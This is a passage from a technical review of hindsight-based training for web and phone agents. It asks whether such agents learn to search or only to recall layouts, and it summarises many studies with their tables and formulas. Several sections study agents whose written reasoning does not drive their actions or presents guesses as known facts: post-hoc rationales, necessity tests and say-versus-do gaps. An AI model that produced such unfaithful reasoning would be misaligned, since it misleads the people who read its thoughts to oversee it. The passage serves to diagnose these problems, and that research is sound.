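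*What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) notes that other recent studies found gains even when the teacher had no solution to the problem at hand, so a gain from self-distillation doesn't prove that the hint was responsible. In Li and colleagues' table only the hint changes, which makes it more likely that the screenshot caused the gain. Giving the teacher an unrelated screenshot would be an even stricter control.

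The paper's most direct test of retrofitted rationales compares GHD with a STaR-style method, in which the informed teacher writes a corrected thought and action and the student trains on them as ordinary text. GHD did better whether the teacher had the next screenshot, the correct action with its reasoning, or a highlight on the correct button. Given the same information, correcting the student's own thought therefore worked better than writing a new one.

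Showing a model what happens next isn't enough if the training doesn't connect it to the task. Li and colleagues also gave the model two screens and had it work out which action led from one to the other. Adding this exercise to GRPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score by only 0.28 points.

The screenshot works better alone than with the action, they suggest, because some demonstrations contain redundant steps. A teacher that has the action can copy such a step and pass the gate. The screenshot alone gives a teacher no reason to take the step, so the gate tends to reject the step.

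That is useful for filtering out mistakes, but it could also filter out search. Suppose a demonstration opens File first to look for Soft Wrap, and the next screen shows a menu without it. The teacher may then fail to recover the click on File. If so, GRPO still rewards the click, but the student gets no distilled reasoning for why it was a sensible first guess.

GHD's AndroidWorld results are another hint that it may favor recall. The table compares them with those published for OpenMobile, the project that supplied the training data. Pass@1 is the success rate for a single attempt, and Pass@3 is the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts.

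| Agent | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMobile, 7B | 51.7 | 68.1 |
| GHD, 7B | 52.7 | 64.7 |
| OpenMobile, 8B | 64.7 | 78.0 |
| GHD, 8B | 66.5 | 73.3 |

GHD scores higher with one attempt but lower with three. One would expect this if its agents tend to repeat the same route, right or wrong, while OpenMobile's agents vary more between attempts. But the settings differ. Li and colleagues shrank the screenshots to about a third of the usual number of visual tokens, which lowered their starting score, and reinforcement learning by itself may have made the attempts more alike. A Pass@3 score for their own model before GHD would separate these explanations, but they don't report one. On AndroidLab, GHD scores higher on both measures.

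### Does the thought affect the action?

So far the question has been whether the student performs better. It could also learn to produce thoughts that have no bearing on what it does. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, test for this by changing or removing a model's reasoning and checking how likely it still is to give the same answer. Their necessity score is

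$$\text{Nec} = \frac{\log p_{\text{orig}} - \log p_{\text{none}}}{-(\log p_{\text{orig}} + \log p_{\text{none}})}$$

where $p_{\text{orig}}$ is the probability of the answer after the original reasoning, and $p_{\text{none}}$ is its probability when the prompt tells the model not to reason. If these are 0.9 and 0.15, the score is 0.89 and the reasoning is doing most of the work. If both are 0.9, the score is 0 and the reasoning makes no difference.

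To check that the score works, Liu and colleagues trained a model to reason after the fact. They used three kinds of puzzle, such as counting business days between dates, which a small model solved less than 20% of the time without reasoning and more than 90% of the time with it. They put the correct answer in the prompt and trained the model to write out the reasoning. As training went on, its necessity score fell compared with that of a model trained without the answer, so the score detected the after-the-fact reasoning.

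Rewording the reasoning tests whether a model has hidden information in its choice of words, and replacing it with reasoning about an unrelated puzzle tests whether the original content matters at all.

The after-the-fact model trained on the same forward reasoning as the healthy model, and it still had the answer in its prompt during the test. A web agent's student trained on retrofitted thoughts is in nearly the reverse position, because it learns from reasoning written with knowledge of the outcome and then has to act without that knowledge. The experiment shows that the test can detect reasoning a model doesn't need, but not whether training on retrofitted data produces such reasoning.

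Necessity also doesn't measure whether a thought is justified. Suppose a student writes "Soft Wrap is in the View menu" before opening that menu, then clicks View. If it would have clicked View without the thought, the thought was unnecessary. Otherwise, the thought drove the click and would count as healthy under the test, even though the student hadn't yet seen what was in the menu.

### How hindsight can both help and harm

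*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of on-policy self-distillation, borrows a rule from robotics. Giving the teacher extra information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it perceives at test time, and harmful if the student has to assume or memorize it. In one example, a driving program learns with the exact layout of the scene, and a second program learns to imitate it using only a camera. This can work because the camera shows much of the same layout.

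For agents on websites and phones, this rule is a little too strict, because memorizing is useful if the agent will return to the same app. Li and colleagues aim for this explicitly when they write that app knowledge, "once learned, it resolves the same ambiguity the next time it appears". In the terms used here, that is recall. What hindsight can teach depends on whether the information will still be true at test time:

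| What the next screen reveals | Same app at test time | App with a different layout |
|---|---|---|
| A common convention, such as display options being under View | helps | helps if the app follows the convention |
| One app's own layout, such as Soft Wrap being under Edit | helps | misleads |
| A detail of one run, such as which unread email contains a booking code | doesn't help | doesn't help |

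GHD's gains could come from either of the first two rows. The paper doesn't separate results for apps that appeared in the training data from results for new ones, and it measures completed tasks without checking whether the agent's thoughts were true or supported by the screen.

The gate checks that the teacher found the demonstrated action, but not that the student could have found it from the information it had. In the booking-code case, a teacher that sees the opened email can easily tell which email the demonstration chose. The gate accepts the correction, and the student learns to prefer one email over the others for a reason it couldn't have known.

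Training can also use the next screen without letting it influence the choice of action. In *Learn How to Act from Your Own Interactions* (2026), one kind of hint comes from a teacher that has seen the action and its result. This hint affects only the notes that the student writes for later steps, after it has chosen the action. The student can learn what is worth remembering without learning to justify its click with a screen it hasn't seen.

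When a thought written after the outcome is known does affect the click, its wording determines whether the student can honestly reuse it. "Soft Wrap is in the View menu" is a correct memory on the app where the student learned it, but if the student writes the same sentence on an unfamiliar site, it is presenting a guess as a memory.

This can happen even if every training thought is true. In the three-menu example, a teacher that has seen the outcome favors "the setting is in menu A", B or C, whichever is correct on that site. The imitation gap argument implies that the student, which can't tell which menu is correct, learns to state all three as facts. "I'll try menu A first" would be an honest thought on every site, but a teacher that already knows where the setting is has little reason to prefer it.

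## Do the trained agents search, or only act as if they knew where things are?

A trained agent that writes "the setting is in menu A" before opening any menu may still search well if it closes menu A and tries another when the setting isn't there. Search and recall differ mainly after a wrong guess, so a test has to make the agent guess wrong sometimes.

### What would separate search from recall

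Four kinds of evidence would help:

- Success on unfamiliar layouts. This rules out memory of one particular site, but not memory of a convention, such as display options being under View. The best test sites therefore break some conventions.
- Behavior after someone moves a control, especially the second click, since both kinds of agent may try the old place first.
- Recovery from a wrong first guess, including whether the agent keeps track of the places it has ruled out.
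- Thoughts that cite what the agent has already seen, such as "Soft Wrap wasn't under View". This is weaker evidence than the clicks, since an agent can write such a thought and then ignore it.

A benchmark score on familiar sites is a poor substitute for any of these. Suppose a task depends on finding one option. If the agent's first guess is right with probability $p$, and it recovers from a wrong guess with probability $r$, its success rate is

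$$S = p + (1-p)\,r$$

On a site from the training data, $p$ might be 0.95. An agent that never recovers then succeeds 95% of the time and one that always recovers succeeds 100% of the time, but a slightly better memory would also close that gap. On a site that keeps the option somewhere unusual, $p$ might be 0.2, so the two agents succeed 20% and 100% of the time. The gains that NNetNav's students carried over to new sites are ambiguous because they, too, could come from either better recovery or better memory.

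### Renaming the controls

*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a method close to the moved-control test, called PIPE (Perturb Interface Protocol for Evaluation), which renames controls instead of moving them. In most of its environments, the agent acts by writing text commands, and the prompt lists the available actions and describes what each one does. One version of PIPE replaces the action names with synonyms, so "click" becomes "press". The other replaces them with meaningless symbols, which forces the agent to rely on the descriptions. Only the names change, not the tasks or what the actions do, so an agent that understands its actions should cope fairly easily.

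If $s_0$ is the original score and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the scores with synonyms and symbols, the effect of renaming is

$$\Delta = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{2} - s_0$$

Gu and colleagues used 16 environments from two collections, AgentBench and AgentGym. For AgentBench, they tested agents that other groups had trained on AgentBench runs, including AgentLM, a family of Llama 2 models. On the shopping task WebShop, the mid-sized AgentLM fell from 61.2 to 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with symbols. It is unclear how much of this drop comes from the training, because the study compared these agents with GPT models rather than with Llama 2 before the training. GPT-5-mini also fell from 36.2 to 1.3 with symbols, though it handled the synonyms.

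The AgentGym results are cleaner because Gu and colleagues trained four models themselves and tested each one before and after training. The table shows scores out of 100 for two of the models. "Renamed" is the average of the synonym and symbol scores.

| Environment and model | Untrained, original names | Untrained, renamed | Trained, original names | Trained, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen3-8B | 10.8 | 13.9 | 86.4 | 82.6 |
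| WebShop, Gemma3-12B | 16.0 | 13.2 | 86.5 | 77.4 |
| SciWorld, Qwen3-8B | 60.1 | 53.0 | 86.2 | 63.3 |
| SciWorld, Gemma3-12B | 38.7 | 32.7 | 84.7 | 53.8 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B | 46.0 | 49.5 | 51.0 | 37.0 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma3-12B | 22.5 | 26.0 | 46.0 | 22.3 |

In WebShop, most of the improvement from training remained after the renaming. In SciWorld, which simulates science experiments, less than half of it did. In the household tasks of ALFWorld, training raised scores with the old names but lowered them with the new ones, where three of the four models did worse than before training. Averaged over all ten AgentGym environments and all four models, renaming lowered scores by 1.9 points before training and 8.1 points after.

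Gu and colleagues suggest that agents memorize names when they have to learn many actions from limited data, as in ALFWorld and SciWorld, and learn meanings when there are few actions and plenty of examples. Their explanation is plausible, but they compared existing environments rather than varying the number of actions within one.

In one WebShop task, a trained agent tried to click a filter, was told that "click" was invalid and to use "press", and then tried to click something else. An ALFWorld agent likewise used "go to" again after being told to use "navigate to". The untrained models almost never used the old names in these two environments, except for one small model in WebShop. An agent that ignores an explicit correction seems unlikely to do better when a menu lacks the right option.

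### Choosing between two names

A lower score after renaming could reflect an old habit or trouble with the new names. To isolate the habit, Gu and colleagues made both names work and counted which one the agent used. Their measure is Interface Reliance (IR):

$$\mathrm{IR} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \frac{n^{(k)}_{\text{old}} + \alpha}{n^{(k)}_{\text{new}} + \alpha}\right)$$

Here $K$ is the number of tasks, $n^{(k)}_{\text{old}}$ and $n^{(k)}_{\text{new}}$ are the number of times the agent used each kind of name in task $k$, and $\alpha = 1$ prevents division by zero. An IR of 1 means no preference. If an agent uses old names nine times and new names zero times in a task, its ratio for that task is 10. Gu and colleagues ran every test twice, with the two lists of names in opposite orders, in case agents favor whichever list comes first.

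In AgentBench's version of ALFWorld, two AgentLM models had IRs of 15.5 and 9.9, compared with 0.96 for GPT-3.5 and 1.23 for an untrained Qwen3-14B. In SciWorld, training raised Qwen3-8B's IR from 0.53 to 2.65 and Gemma3-12B's from 0.22 to 4.20. In many other environments, IR stayed near 1.

One of those was AgentBench's WebShop, where AgentLM had no clear preference even though renaming had reduced its score almost to zero. A task in which an agent uses neither name also counts as 1, so an IR near 1 doesn't necessarily mean the agent understands both.

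Gu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B for eight passes over the data and tested it during training. On a database task, early training raised the score with the original names but lowered it with new ones, and the gap later narrowed. A builder who chooses a checkpoint by its ordinary benchmark score could therefore end up with an unusually brittle one.

Training also made all four models worse at two AgentGym games that require search, even with the original names. In Maze, the agent has to find its way to a target, and in Wordle it has to narrow down a hidden word from feedback on its guesses. Qwen3-8B fell from 80% to 16% on Maze and from 88% to 20% on Wordle. Each game has only 25 tasks, but these drops are too large to be noise. Imitation may have weakened the models' ability to use feedback, or it may simply have taught them to reason more briefly.

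PIPE tests training on trajectories in general, not on hindsight data. Its training trajectories came from strong models that had their instructions from the start. The controls stayed where they were and the prompt listed the new names, so the agent didn't have to search for anything. The results show that fine-tuned agents can rely on memorized details without this being visible in their scores, but hindsight labels or thoughts could increase that reliance, reduce it or have no effect.

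### Do the thoughts match the clicks?

An agent could also recall the correct click and write a thought that has little to do with it. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, looked for such mismatches in phone agents. At each step of a recorded demonstration, the agent writes a thought and picks an action. An evaluator model reads the thought, along with the screen and any history the agent uses, and predicts the action it implies. Dong and colleagues then compare the agent's action and the evaluator's prediction with the recorded action.

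An execution gap (EG) occurs when the thought implies the recorded action but the agent does something else. A reasoning gap (RG) is the reverse. If $T$ is the share of steps on which the thought matches the recording, and $A$ is the share on which the action does, then

$$T - A = \mathrm{EG} - \mathrm{RG}$$

In tests of six models on three benchmarks, the thoughts matched the recording more often than the actions did in 14 of the 18 combinations. Execution gaps, where the agent stated the right action but failed to carry it out, perhaps by tapping the wrong spot, were therefore usually more common than cases where the action was right but the thought was wrong. Larger versions of one agent, UI-TARS, had smaller gaps of both kinds, but even the largest had an execution gap on more than 10% of steps.

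Reasoning gaps, which are more relevant to recall, outnumbered execution gaps for AgentCPM-GUI and UI-TARS on the AITZ benchmark. Dong and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts from supervised fine-tuning, where the agent learns which action goes with which screen and disregards its own thought. Their explanation fits the concern about retrofitted rationales, but it is an interpretation, because they didn't train the same agent with and without the suspect data.

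The evaluator also adds some uncertainty. It is AgentCPM-GUI, one of the agents under test. Because its input includes the screen, it can choose the right action even when the thought is vague, which would inflate the execution gap. It agreed well with human annotators on a sample from 1,800 steps, but that sample left out the steps on which the two annotators disagreed or couldn't decide.

Even a perfect evaluator would not measure search. Suppose the recorded action is to open View, with every menu still closed:

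| Thought | Click | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| "Soft Wrap is in the View menu." | View | both correct |
| "I'll open View." | File | execution gap |
| "I'll open File." | View | reasoning gap |
| "It could be a document setting, so I'll try File first." | File | both wrong |

The method scores agents on their agreement with a recording, which often comes from someone who knew the app. The first agent therefore gets full marks for stating something it hasn't seen, while the last gets none, even though it makes a reasonable guess, says it is guessing and acts accordingly.

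### Signs of deliberation

Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, counted behaviors that look more like search. They studied training in which a model practices predicting what it will observe after an action. They used reinforcement learning and self-distillation, not hindsight data, but their controls are useful here.

In the reinforcement learning version, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gets a higher reward the closer its prediction is to the real next observation. One control instead rewards similarity to an observation from an unrelated step, and another sets the reward by coin flip. The table gives results on ALFWorld when the prompt lists the valid actions.

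| Reward during training | Tasks solved in one attempt (%) | Thoughts that mention an observed object (%) | Thoughts that revise an action (%) | Thoughts that compare actions (%) | Steps spent in loops (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.5 | 45.6 | 6.0 | 7.7 | 24.7 |
| True next observation | 37.3 | 63.6 | 11.7 | 12.3 | 3.3 |
| Mismatched observation | 34.6 | 57.7 | 9.3 | 9.7 | 2.1 |
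| Coin flip | 30.4 | 53.0 | 11.7 | 12.7 | 1.9 |

All of the signs of deliberation increased, even when the reward carried no information about the environment. Without the list of valid actions, the coin-flip agent revised and compared its actions more often than the agent trained on true observations. So more deliberation after training on a dataset doesn't show that the dataset taught the agent how its environment works.

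Che and colleagues attribute the shared gains to the training process itself. Part of the change is simply a drop in steps where the agent failed to execute an action, from 63% for the untrained model to 20% for the coin-flip agent. The counts of revisions and comparisons are also small. Another model labeled 300 thoughts for each row, so the rise from 6.0% to 11.7% means 17 more revised actions.

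These behaviors are worth counting because the students whose AIME math scores fell also expressed less doubt. But revising a plan within a thought is not the same as recovering from a failed action. In a published example, an agent holding an apple reasons that the microwave won't work, considers the stove and then uses the microwave anyway. It succeeds, and the thought counts as a revision even though its reasoning was wrong. Mentioning an object also doesn't prove that the object influenced the choice. The drop in looping is better evidence because it concerns what the agent did, but an agent can stop repeating itself without searching sensibly.

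The self-distillation version included a control similar to the one missing from the phone experiments with the next screenshot. While a student practiced predicting the next observation, its teacher saw either the true one or a mismatched one. The student's success rate rose from 11.5% to 29.3% with the true observation and to 26.7% with the mismatched one, so about 85% of the gain didn't depend on the right information. This is a good reason to run the same control on the phone agents, though it isn't direct evidence about them, because their teacher corrected their choice of action rather than a prediction.

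On VisualWebArena, where agents use websites through screenshots, coin-flip training cut the share of steps spent in loops from 57% to 46%. The share of tasks that the agent solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 34.8% to 39.8%, a gain of 10 tasks out of 201. Che and colleagues present this as a cheaper way to train, but the result also means that a modest gain on a web benchmark can't be credited to the content of the training data without a control.

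### People who search and planners that already know

The closest controlled comparisons of demonstrations with and without searching are older and don't involve websites. *Habitat-Web* (Ramrakhya, Undersander and colleagues, 2022) had people steer a virtual robot through scans of real houses to find objects such as a chair. The people had no map and had to look around. For comparison, a planner that knew the object's location produced the shortest path to it. The human runs averaged 243 steps and the shortest paths 67, so *Habitat-Web* generated more shortest paths to make the total number of steps similar.

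In unfamiliar houses, the agent that imitated 35,000 human runs found the object 31.6% of the time, while the agent that imitated 114,000 shortest paths found it 4.4% of the time. In a sample of episodes categorized by hand, agents trained on human runs searched exhaustively in 55.3% of episodes and peeked into rooms in 19.6%, compared with 10.1% and 3.0% for agents trained on shortest paths.

A second task, moving an object to a given place, was tested both in familiar houses with the objects in new places and in new houses. In the familiar houses, agents trained to imitate people succeeded 17.5% of the time, and agents trained to imitate shortest paths 1.7%. In new houses, the figures were 8.3% and 0.2%. Knowing the house evidently helped little if an agent hadn't learned to search. Ramrakhya and colleagues conclude that an agent can't learn to search from shortest paths because they contain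 no exploration, much as the imitation gap argument predicts.

A year later, *PIRLNav* (2023) added a third source of demonstrations, a program that explores systematically. Agents trained on human demonstrations did better than those trained on the program's demonstrations or on shortest paths, and they stayed ahead after further training with reinforcement learning.

*SPOC* (Ehsani, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) later reported the opposite result. An agent trained on shortest paths in computer-generated houses found the requested object 57.0% of the time in new houses. It looked into rooms, explored and turned back, though no demonstration for this task showed this behavior. Luca Weihs, who had led the work on the imitation gap, was one of the *SPOC* researchers.

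The table shows how changing one part of the setup affected the success rate. The first three rows are for an agent trained only on finding objects, and the rest are for one trained on four tasks.

| Change | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 houses in training instead of 10,000, same number of runs | 57.0 | 43.5 |
| 1,000 runs instead of 100,000 | 57.0 | 19.0 |
| A planner that explores until it sees the object | 57.0 | 46.5 |
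| Training on windows of 10 frames instead of 100 | 55.0 | 34.0 |
| An older image encoder | 55.0 | 19.6 |
| The simulator points out the object when it is in view | 55.0 | 85.0 |

Ehsani and colleagues suggest that earlier attempts failed partly because they used too few houses. This explanation is incomplete, because their agent trained in only 100 houses still succeeded 43.5% of the time. The image encoder and the length of the history mattered more. But poor vision can't fully explain the *Habitat-Web* failure, because a similar agent in the same houses did much better when trained on human runs. The two projects also used different houses, robots and objects, so their success rates of 4.4% and 57.0% aren't directly comparable.

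Shortest paths may still teach a student something about search. If a run starts in the bathroom and the mug is in the kitchen, the robot sees a room without a mug and leaves. It may also pass an open bedroom door and keep going. With enough such runs, and a memory of what it has seen, a student can learn to leave rooms that don't contain the object. A direct run in a text editor doesn't teach this, because the student never sees the contents of a wrong menu. This explanation is untested, but if it is right, the success of *SPOC* is little evidence that the same training would work on websites where the agent has to open things to see inside.

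Examples of search may still be useful despite the exploring planner's poor results. The planner covers a house systematically, whereas a person checks the likely rooms first. The comparison in *PIRLNav* suggests that the quality of the search matters, not just its presence.

### Search inside the model's own text

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, made a similar comparison with the number game Countdown, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They trained one model on correct solutions to 500,000 problems and another on written records of search programs working on the same problems, including wrong attempts and backtracking. Only 57% of these records reached a solution, but the model trained on them solved 51.27% of new problems, compared with 25.73% for the model trained on correct solutions.

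This supports keeping mistakes in the data, but Countdown hides nothing from the player, so it is more like a mathematics problem than a closed menu. The searching model also writes much more text per problem, which gives it more computation and more chances to reach the answer.

*To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) compares the two at equal test-time computation and reports the opposite result. At every budget, models that produced direct solutions to Countdown beat models that backtracked. On a harder version with eight numbers and a longer chain of steps, the gap narrowed, and in some cases the backtracking model won.

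*Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) inserts steps from the best solution into a model's own failed search, so the training text contains both the mistakes and the steps that correct them.

These studies disagree less than their headline results appear to. *Habitat-Web* and *SPOC* both involve hidden information, but the *SPOC* agent had much more varied training, better vision and a longer memory. *Stream of Search* is about how to use computation on a fully visible problem. Many quick guesses can win in Countdown because a wrong guess does no harm and arithmetic immediately exposes it. A web agent's wrong click may change the page, submit a form or use up one of a limited number of steps, so recovering within a single attempt matters more.

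### A direct test

None of these studies isolates the effect of hindsight. Doing so would require training students on data that differ only in when a model wrote the thoughts or instructions, then testing those students on a changed layout.

This is fairly simple to test for thoughts. An agent carries out given tasks, writing its thoughts before it knows the outcome, and the experimenters keep its wrong turns in the data. The same model then writes two new versions of the thoughts, one with access to the next click and one with access to the whole run. The original and the two rewrites have the same instructions, pages and clicks, and their thoughts are about the same length. The experimenters train a separate student model on each version.

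The effect of instructions is harder to isolate, because an agent that has a task acts differently from one that doesn't. Relabeling the same runs afterwards would test only the instruction's wording. Comparing those runs with exploratory ones would test the whole procedure, including lucky clicks, but the two sets would also differ in other ways. Matching the two sets for numbers of steps and wrong turns would help separate these effects.

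Each test site would have two versions, one with the training layout and one with some options moved to other menus without being renamed. A few tasks would require an option that no longer exists, to check whether the agent searches before giving up. Besides success, the experimenters would record the agent's first click after a wrong guess, its returns to menus it had already ruled out, and any thoughts in which it claims to know the location of something it hasn't yet seen.

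With three menus, all the students may first open the one where the option used to be, which leaves two. An agent that searches without repeating itself then finds the option after 1.5 more menus on average. One that forgets where it has looked and picks at random among all three needs 3 more on average, and one that can only recall doesn't find it at all. If the students perform equally on the original sites, but the one trained on whole-run thoughts recovers less often on the altered copies, the hindsight in those thoughts caused the difference. Detecting a fall in success from 60% to 50% would take about 390 separate tasks per student at the usual statistical thresholds, which is more than most experiments on hindsight data have used.

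## Which changes to the data or the training teach an agent to search?

An agent can learn to search only if its training includes some searching. Runs that go straight to the target include none, and cleaning the record of the Soft Wrap run removes its two wrong menus. Several methods put wrong guesses back into the training, though their designers mostly had other aims, such as producing more tasks.

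### Solving a discovered task afresh

One option is to keep the task that exploration turned up and discard the run that revealed it. Mai, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *CuES*, do this for environments that come without any training tasks:

1. An explorer makes 500 runs of up to 30 steps. It keeps a memory of the actions it has tried in each place and prefers new ones.
2. A model reads 30 consecutive steps at a time and picks out stretches that achieve something. For each stretch it writes a goal and a guideline, which is the list of actions that achieved it.
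3. Another agent gets the goal and the guideline and tries to repeat the task. A judge accepts the task if the agent reaches the goal by roughly the same path.
4. A model writes easier versions of the accepted goals by adding hints from the guideline.

The repeat run in step 3 is used to check the task. It would be a poor demonstration of search, because the agent follows a list. The student then trains by reinforcement learning on its own attempts, in which it sees the goal but not the guideline. If it looks for Soft Wrap under File, it gets the File menu and has to continue from there.

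Some hindsight still returns through the hints and the guideline. The hints can turn a goal into a set of directions, although the data also keeps the version without hints. A judge model uses the guideline to help decide whether an attempt deserves a reward. If the judge reads the guideline too literally, it could deny the reward to an agent that takes a different route and finds Soft Wrap through the command search box.

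The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B. AppWorld simulates apps such as Spotify, and BFCL tests sequences of calls to software tools. The last column gives the share of proposed tasks that passed the check in step 3 under the default settings.

| Environment | Before training (%) | After training (%) | Tasks that passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 14.29 | 45.24 | 61.6 |
| WebShop | 23.74 | 64.10 | 16.7 |
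| BFCL | 31.50 | 44.15 | – |
| Average | 23.18 | 51.16 | – |

These gains are large, but they are measured against an untrained model. Reinforcement learning on human-written tasks from the same environments might have done as well. The agent was also tested in the environments it trained in, so it could have learned what each tool does and had less need to search.

The pass rates suggest that relabeling in general can produce unreliable tasks. On WebShop, five out of six tasks failed the check, even though each came from a real run and the agent had the list of actions. Some labels were presumably wrong. A segment from the middle of a run may also depend on what the explorer did earlier, so an agent starting from the beginning couldn't repeat it.

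In NNetNav, unchecked fresh runs were slightly worse training data than hindsight runs, so fresh attempts aren't automatically better. Reinforcement learning avoids teaching the student to imitate failures, but the student has to make many attempts in a working environment.

### Questions written backwards from web pages

Deep-research agents answer questions by searching the web and reading pages, sometimes over dozens of steps. *WebSailor* (Li, Zhang and Yin, 2025) creates training questions for them by collecting facts first and then writing questions about those facts. A program starts from an obscure entity, collects pages about it and moves on to related entities until it has a graph of connected facts. A model then picks part of the graph, writes a question and its answer, and makes the details vague, so that an exact date becomes "the early 2010s" and a founder's name becomes an initial.

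The question's writer has already seen the answer, just like the labeler of a finished run. But a separate solver then gets the question and has to find the answer with a search engine and a page reader. It chooses each action from

$$\pi(a_t \mid q,\ h_t)$$

where $q$ is the question and $h_t$ is what the solver has seen and done so far. The answer and the graph don't appear in the formula, so the run is forward even though the question isn't. The solver's wrong searches are real guesses, and a student in the same position could have made them for the same reasons.

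The builder uses the answer only after a run ends, to select the runs that got it right. This still selects for luck to some extent, but the selected runs include their failed searches. Li and colleagues also keep only runs with more than five tool calls, which favors longer searches. They then discard runs of more than 32,000 tokens, which removes the longest searches.

The thoughts are another matter. The solver writes its own as it goes, but they are so long that they would overflow the student's input, and Li and colleagues don't want the student to copy their style. They throw these thoughts away and have another model write short replacements:

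$$\hat z_t \sim p(z \mid h_t,\ a_t,\ o_{t+1})$$

An annotator model writes the replacement thought $\hat z_t$ with access to the chosen action $a_t$ and its result $o_{t+1}$. Before a search that finds nothing, an honest thought would be "this might turn up the founder", but the annotator already has the empty results and may write a thought that reflects them. Shortening the solver's original thoughts without giving the annotator the result would have saved the same space with less risk.

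The finished agents beat other open agents on BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-find facts. They were trained first on just over 2,000 of these runs and then with reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from this result what the rewritten thoughts contributed.

Backward questions can also be flawed themselves. One published example asks for a piece of music associated with a South American capital, but its listed answer is "the Rue de Rivoli", a street in Paris. If a stored answer is wrong, the filter discards the runs that found the right one.

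A question can also make the search unnecessary. *WebShaper* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a question may contain a fact linked directly to the answer, which lets an agent guess the answer and ignore the other clues. It lengthens questions by replacing a stated fact with a smaller question whose answer is that fact. In a question about a player, for example, "a club founded in 1966" might replace the club's name, so the agent has to find the club before it can look for the player. The starting questions come from random walks through Wikipedia, and a solver tries each one five times. Those it never answers correctly are dropped.

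### Learning from the miss

When an agent looking for line numbers ends up at Soft Wrap, plain relabeled imitation trains on the hit and ignores the miss:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t,\ g')\big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the current state and $g'$ is the goal the agent happened to reach. The original goal $g$ isn't in the formula, so the student can't learn that the agent missed it.

The method in *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure*, goal-conditioned supervised learning with negative feedback (GCSL-NF), uses each run twice. Its model $p_\theta(g \mid s, a)$ estimates the chance of reaching goal $g$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Training minimizes

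$$\mathbb{E}\Big[H\big(p_\theta(g' \mid s_t,a_t),\,1\big) + \alpha\sum_{a} H\big(p_\theta(g' \mid s_t,a),\,0\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\gamma^{T-t}\,H\big(p_\theta(g \mid s_t,a_t),\ p_\varphi(s_T,g)\big)\Big]$$

where $H(x,y)$ is the cross-entropy, a penalty for an estimate $x$ that is far from its target $y$. The first expectation covers the relabeled goal. It raises the estimate for the recorded action and, with weight $\alpha$, lowers the estimates for all actions a little. The second covers the original goal. Its target $p_\varphi(s_T,g)$ measures how close the final state $s_T$ came to that goal, so a clear miss pulls the estimate towards zero. The factor $\gamma^{T-t}$ gives early actions less of the blame.

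A second model learns the closeness measure from the agent's own runs, without human scoring. States a few steps apart count as close, and states far apart in time or from different runs count as distant.

The second expectation also corrects for lucky guesses. In the three-menu example, suppose the agent gets one click per attempt, with a hit counting as 1 and a miss as 0. With enough data, this part of the training alone would bring the estimates to 50% for A, 30% for B and 20% for C, and the agent would open A. This works even for the explorer that preferred C, because its many misses there now count against C.

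But if the same agent sees only the current screen, it might keep opening A forever on a site where the setting is elsewhere. Negative feedback improves the agent's first guess, but it still needs memory to recover from a bad one.

The experiments used small navigation and robot tasks. GCSL-NF matched or beat earlier relabeling methods on five of them, and it was the only method that reliably learned to push an object to a target. In a test with an obstacle, training on relabeled goals alone got stuck, training on misses alone was slow, and training on both worked best.

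An experiment on unlearning bad habits is closer to our problem. The experimenters first trained each agent briefly to go right whatever its goal, then let it learn normally. Agents trained with plain relabeled imitation never recovered, because relabeling turned every trip to the right into a success at reaching something on the right. GCSL-NF performed almost as well as an agent without the bad start. A rival method that learns by contrasting states from different runs did too, so explicit feedback on the original goal isn't the only way to correct the habit.

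In most of these tasks the goal is a position, so the agent knows where it has to go and learns how to get there. Nobody has to search for anything. Applying the method to web agents would raise further problems:

- A run of free exploration has no original goal to miss. The method suits failed attempts at given tasks, like those in AgentHER, whose DPO data already use the miss in a cruder way.
- Closeness in time is a poor test of an instruction. The checkout page is one click from a completed order, but the agent hasn't bought anything.
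- The low target applies to every action in the run. A sensible look in the wrong menu gets some of the blame for a mistake that came later.

### Rewarding the agent for finding out

In "Hindsight Experience Replay", the goal specifies where the robot arm should move the puck. An instruction like "Turn on Soft Wrap" names a target but not its location. Packer, Abbeel and Gonzalez (2021) went further in *Hindsight Task Relabelling* by not telling the agent its task at all. In their simplest test, a robot gets a reward only near a hidden spot on a semicircle. A good strategy is to travel along the arc until the reward appears, then remember the spot.

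An untrained robot hardly ever finds the hidden spot, so it has nothing to learn from. Packer and colleagues take one of its runs, pick a place it reached and rewrite the rewards as if the hidden spot had been there. The robot isn't told about that place, so it learns to search by working out the task from where it has and hasn't found rewards. The trained robots did about as well as ones that got a continuous signal of their distance from the goal during training. Robots trained without relabeling wandered near the start.

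Too much relabeling taught the robots to search in the wrong places. Relabeling worked best when applied to 10% or 30% of the training batches, compared with over 80% in "Hindsight Experience Replay". At 50% and above, the invented target locations stayed at about a quarter of the real distance, because the robots went no farther than that. Packer and colleagues warn that hindsight tasks can change which exploration strategy is best, and suggest phasing them out during training. Web data could have the same problem if explorers mostly find options near the top of each menu.

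In *Learning to Explore*, Hua, Yue and Ren (2026) directly reward language-model agents for searching. Their method, exploration-aware policy optimization (EAPO), has the agent write two notes with every action. The exploration cue $e_t$ names what the agent needs to find out and which actions might help. The memory $m_t$ summarizes what the agent has found, such as "File and Edit don't contain Soft Wrap". Both notes go into the agent's next input.

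The reward for exploring is

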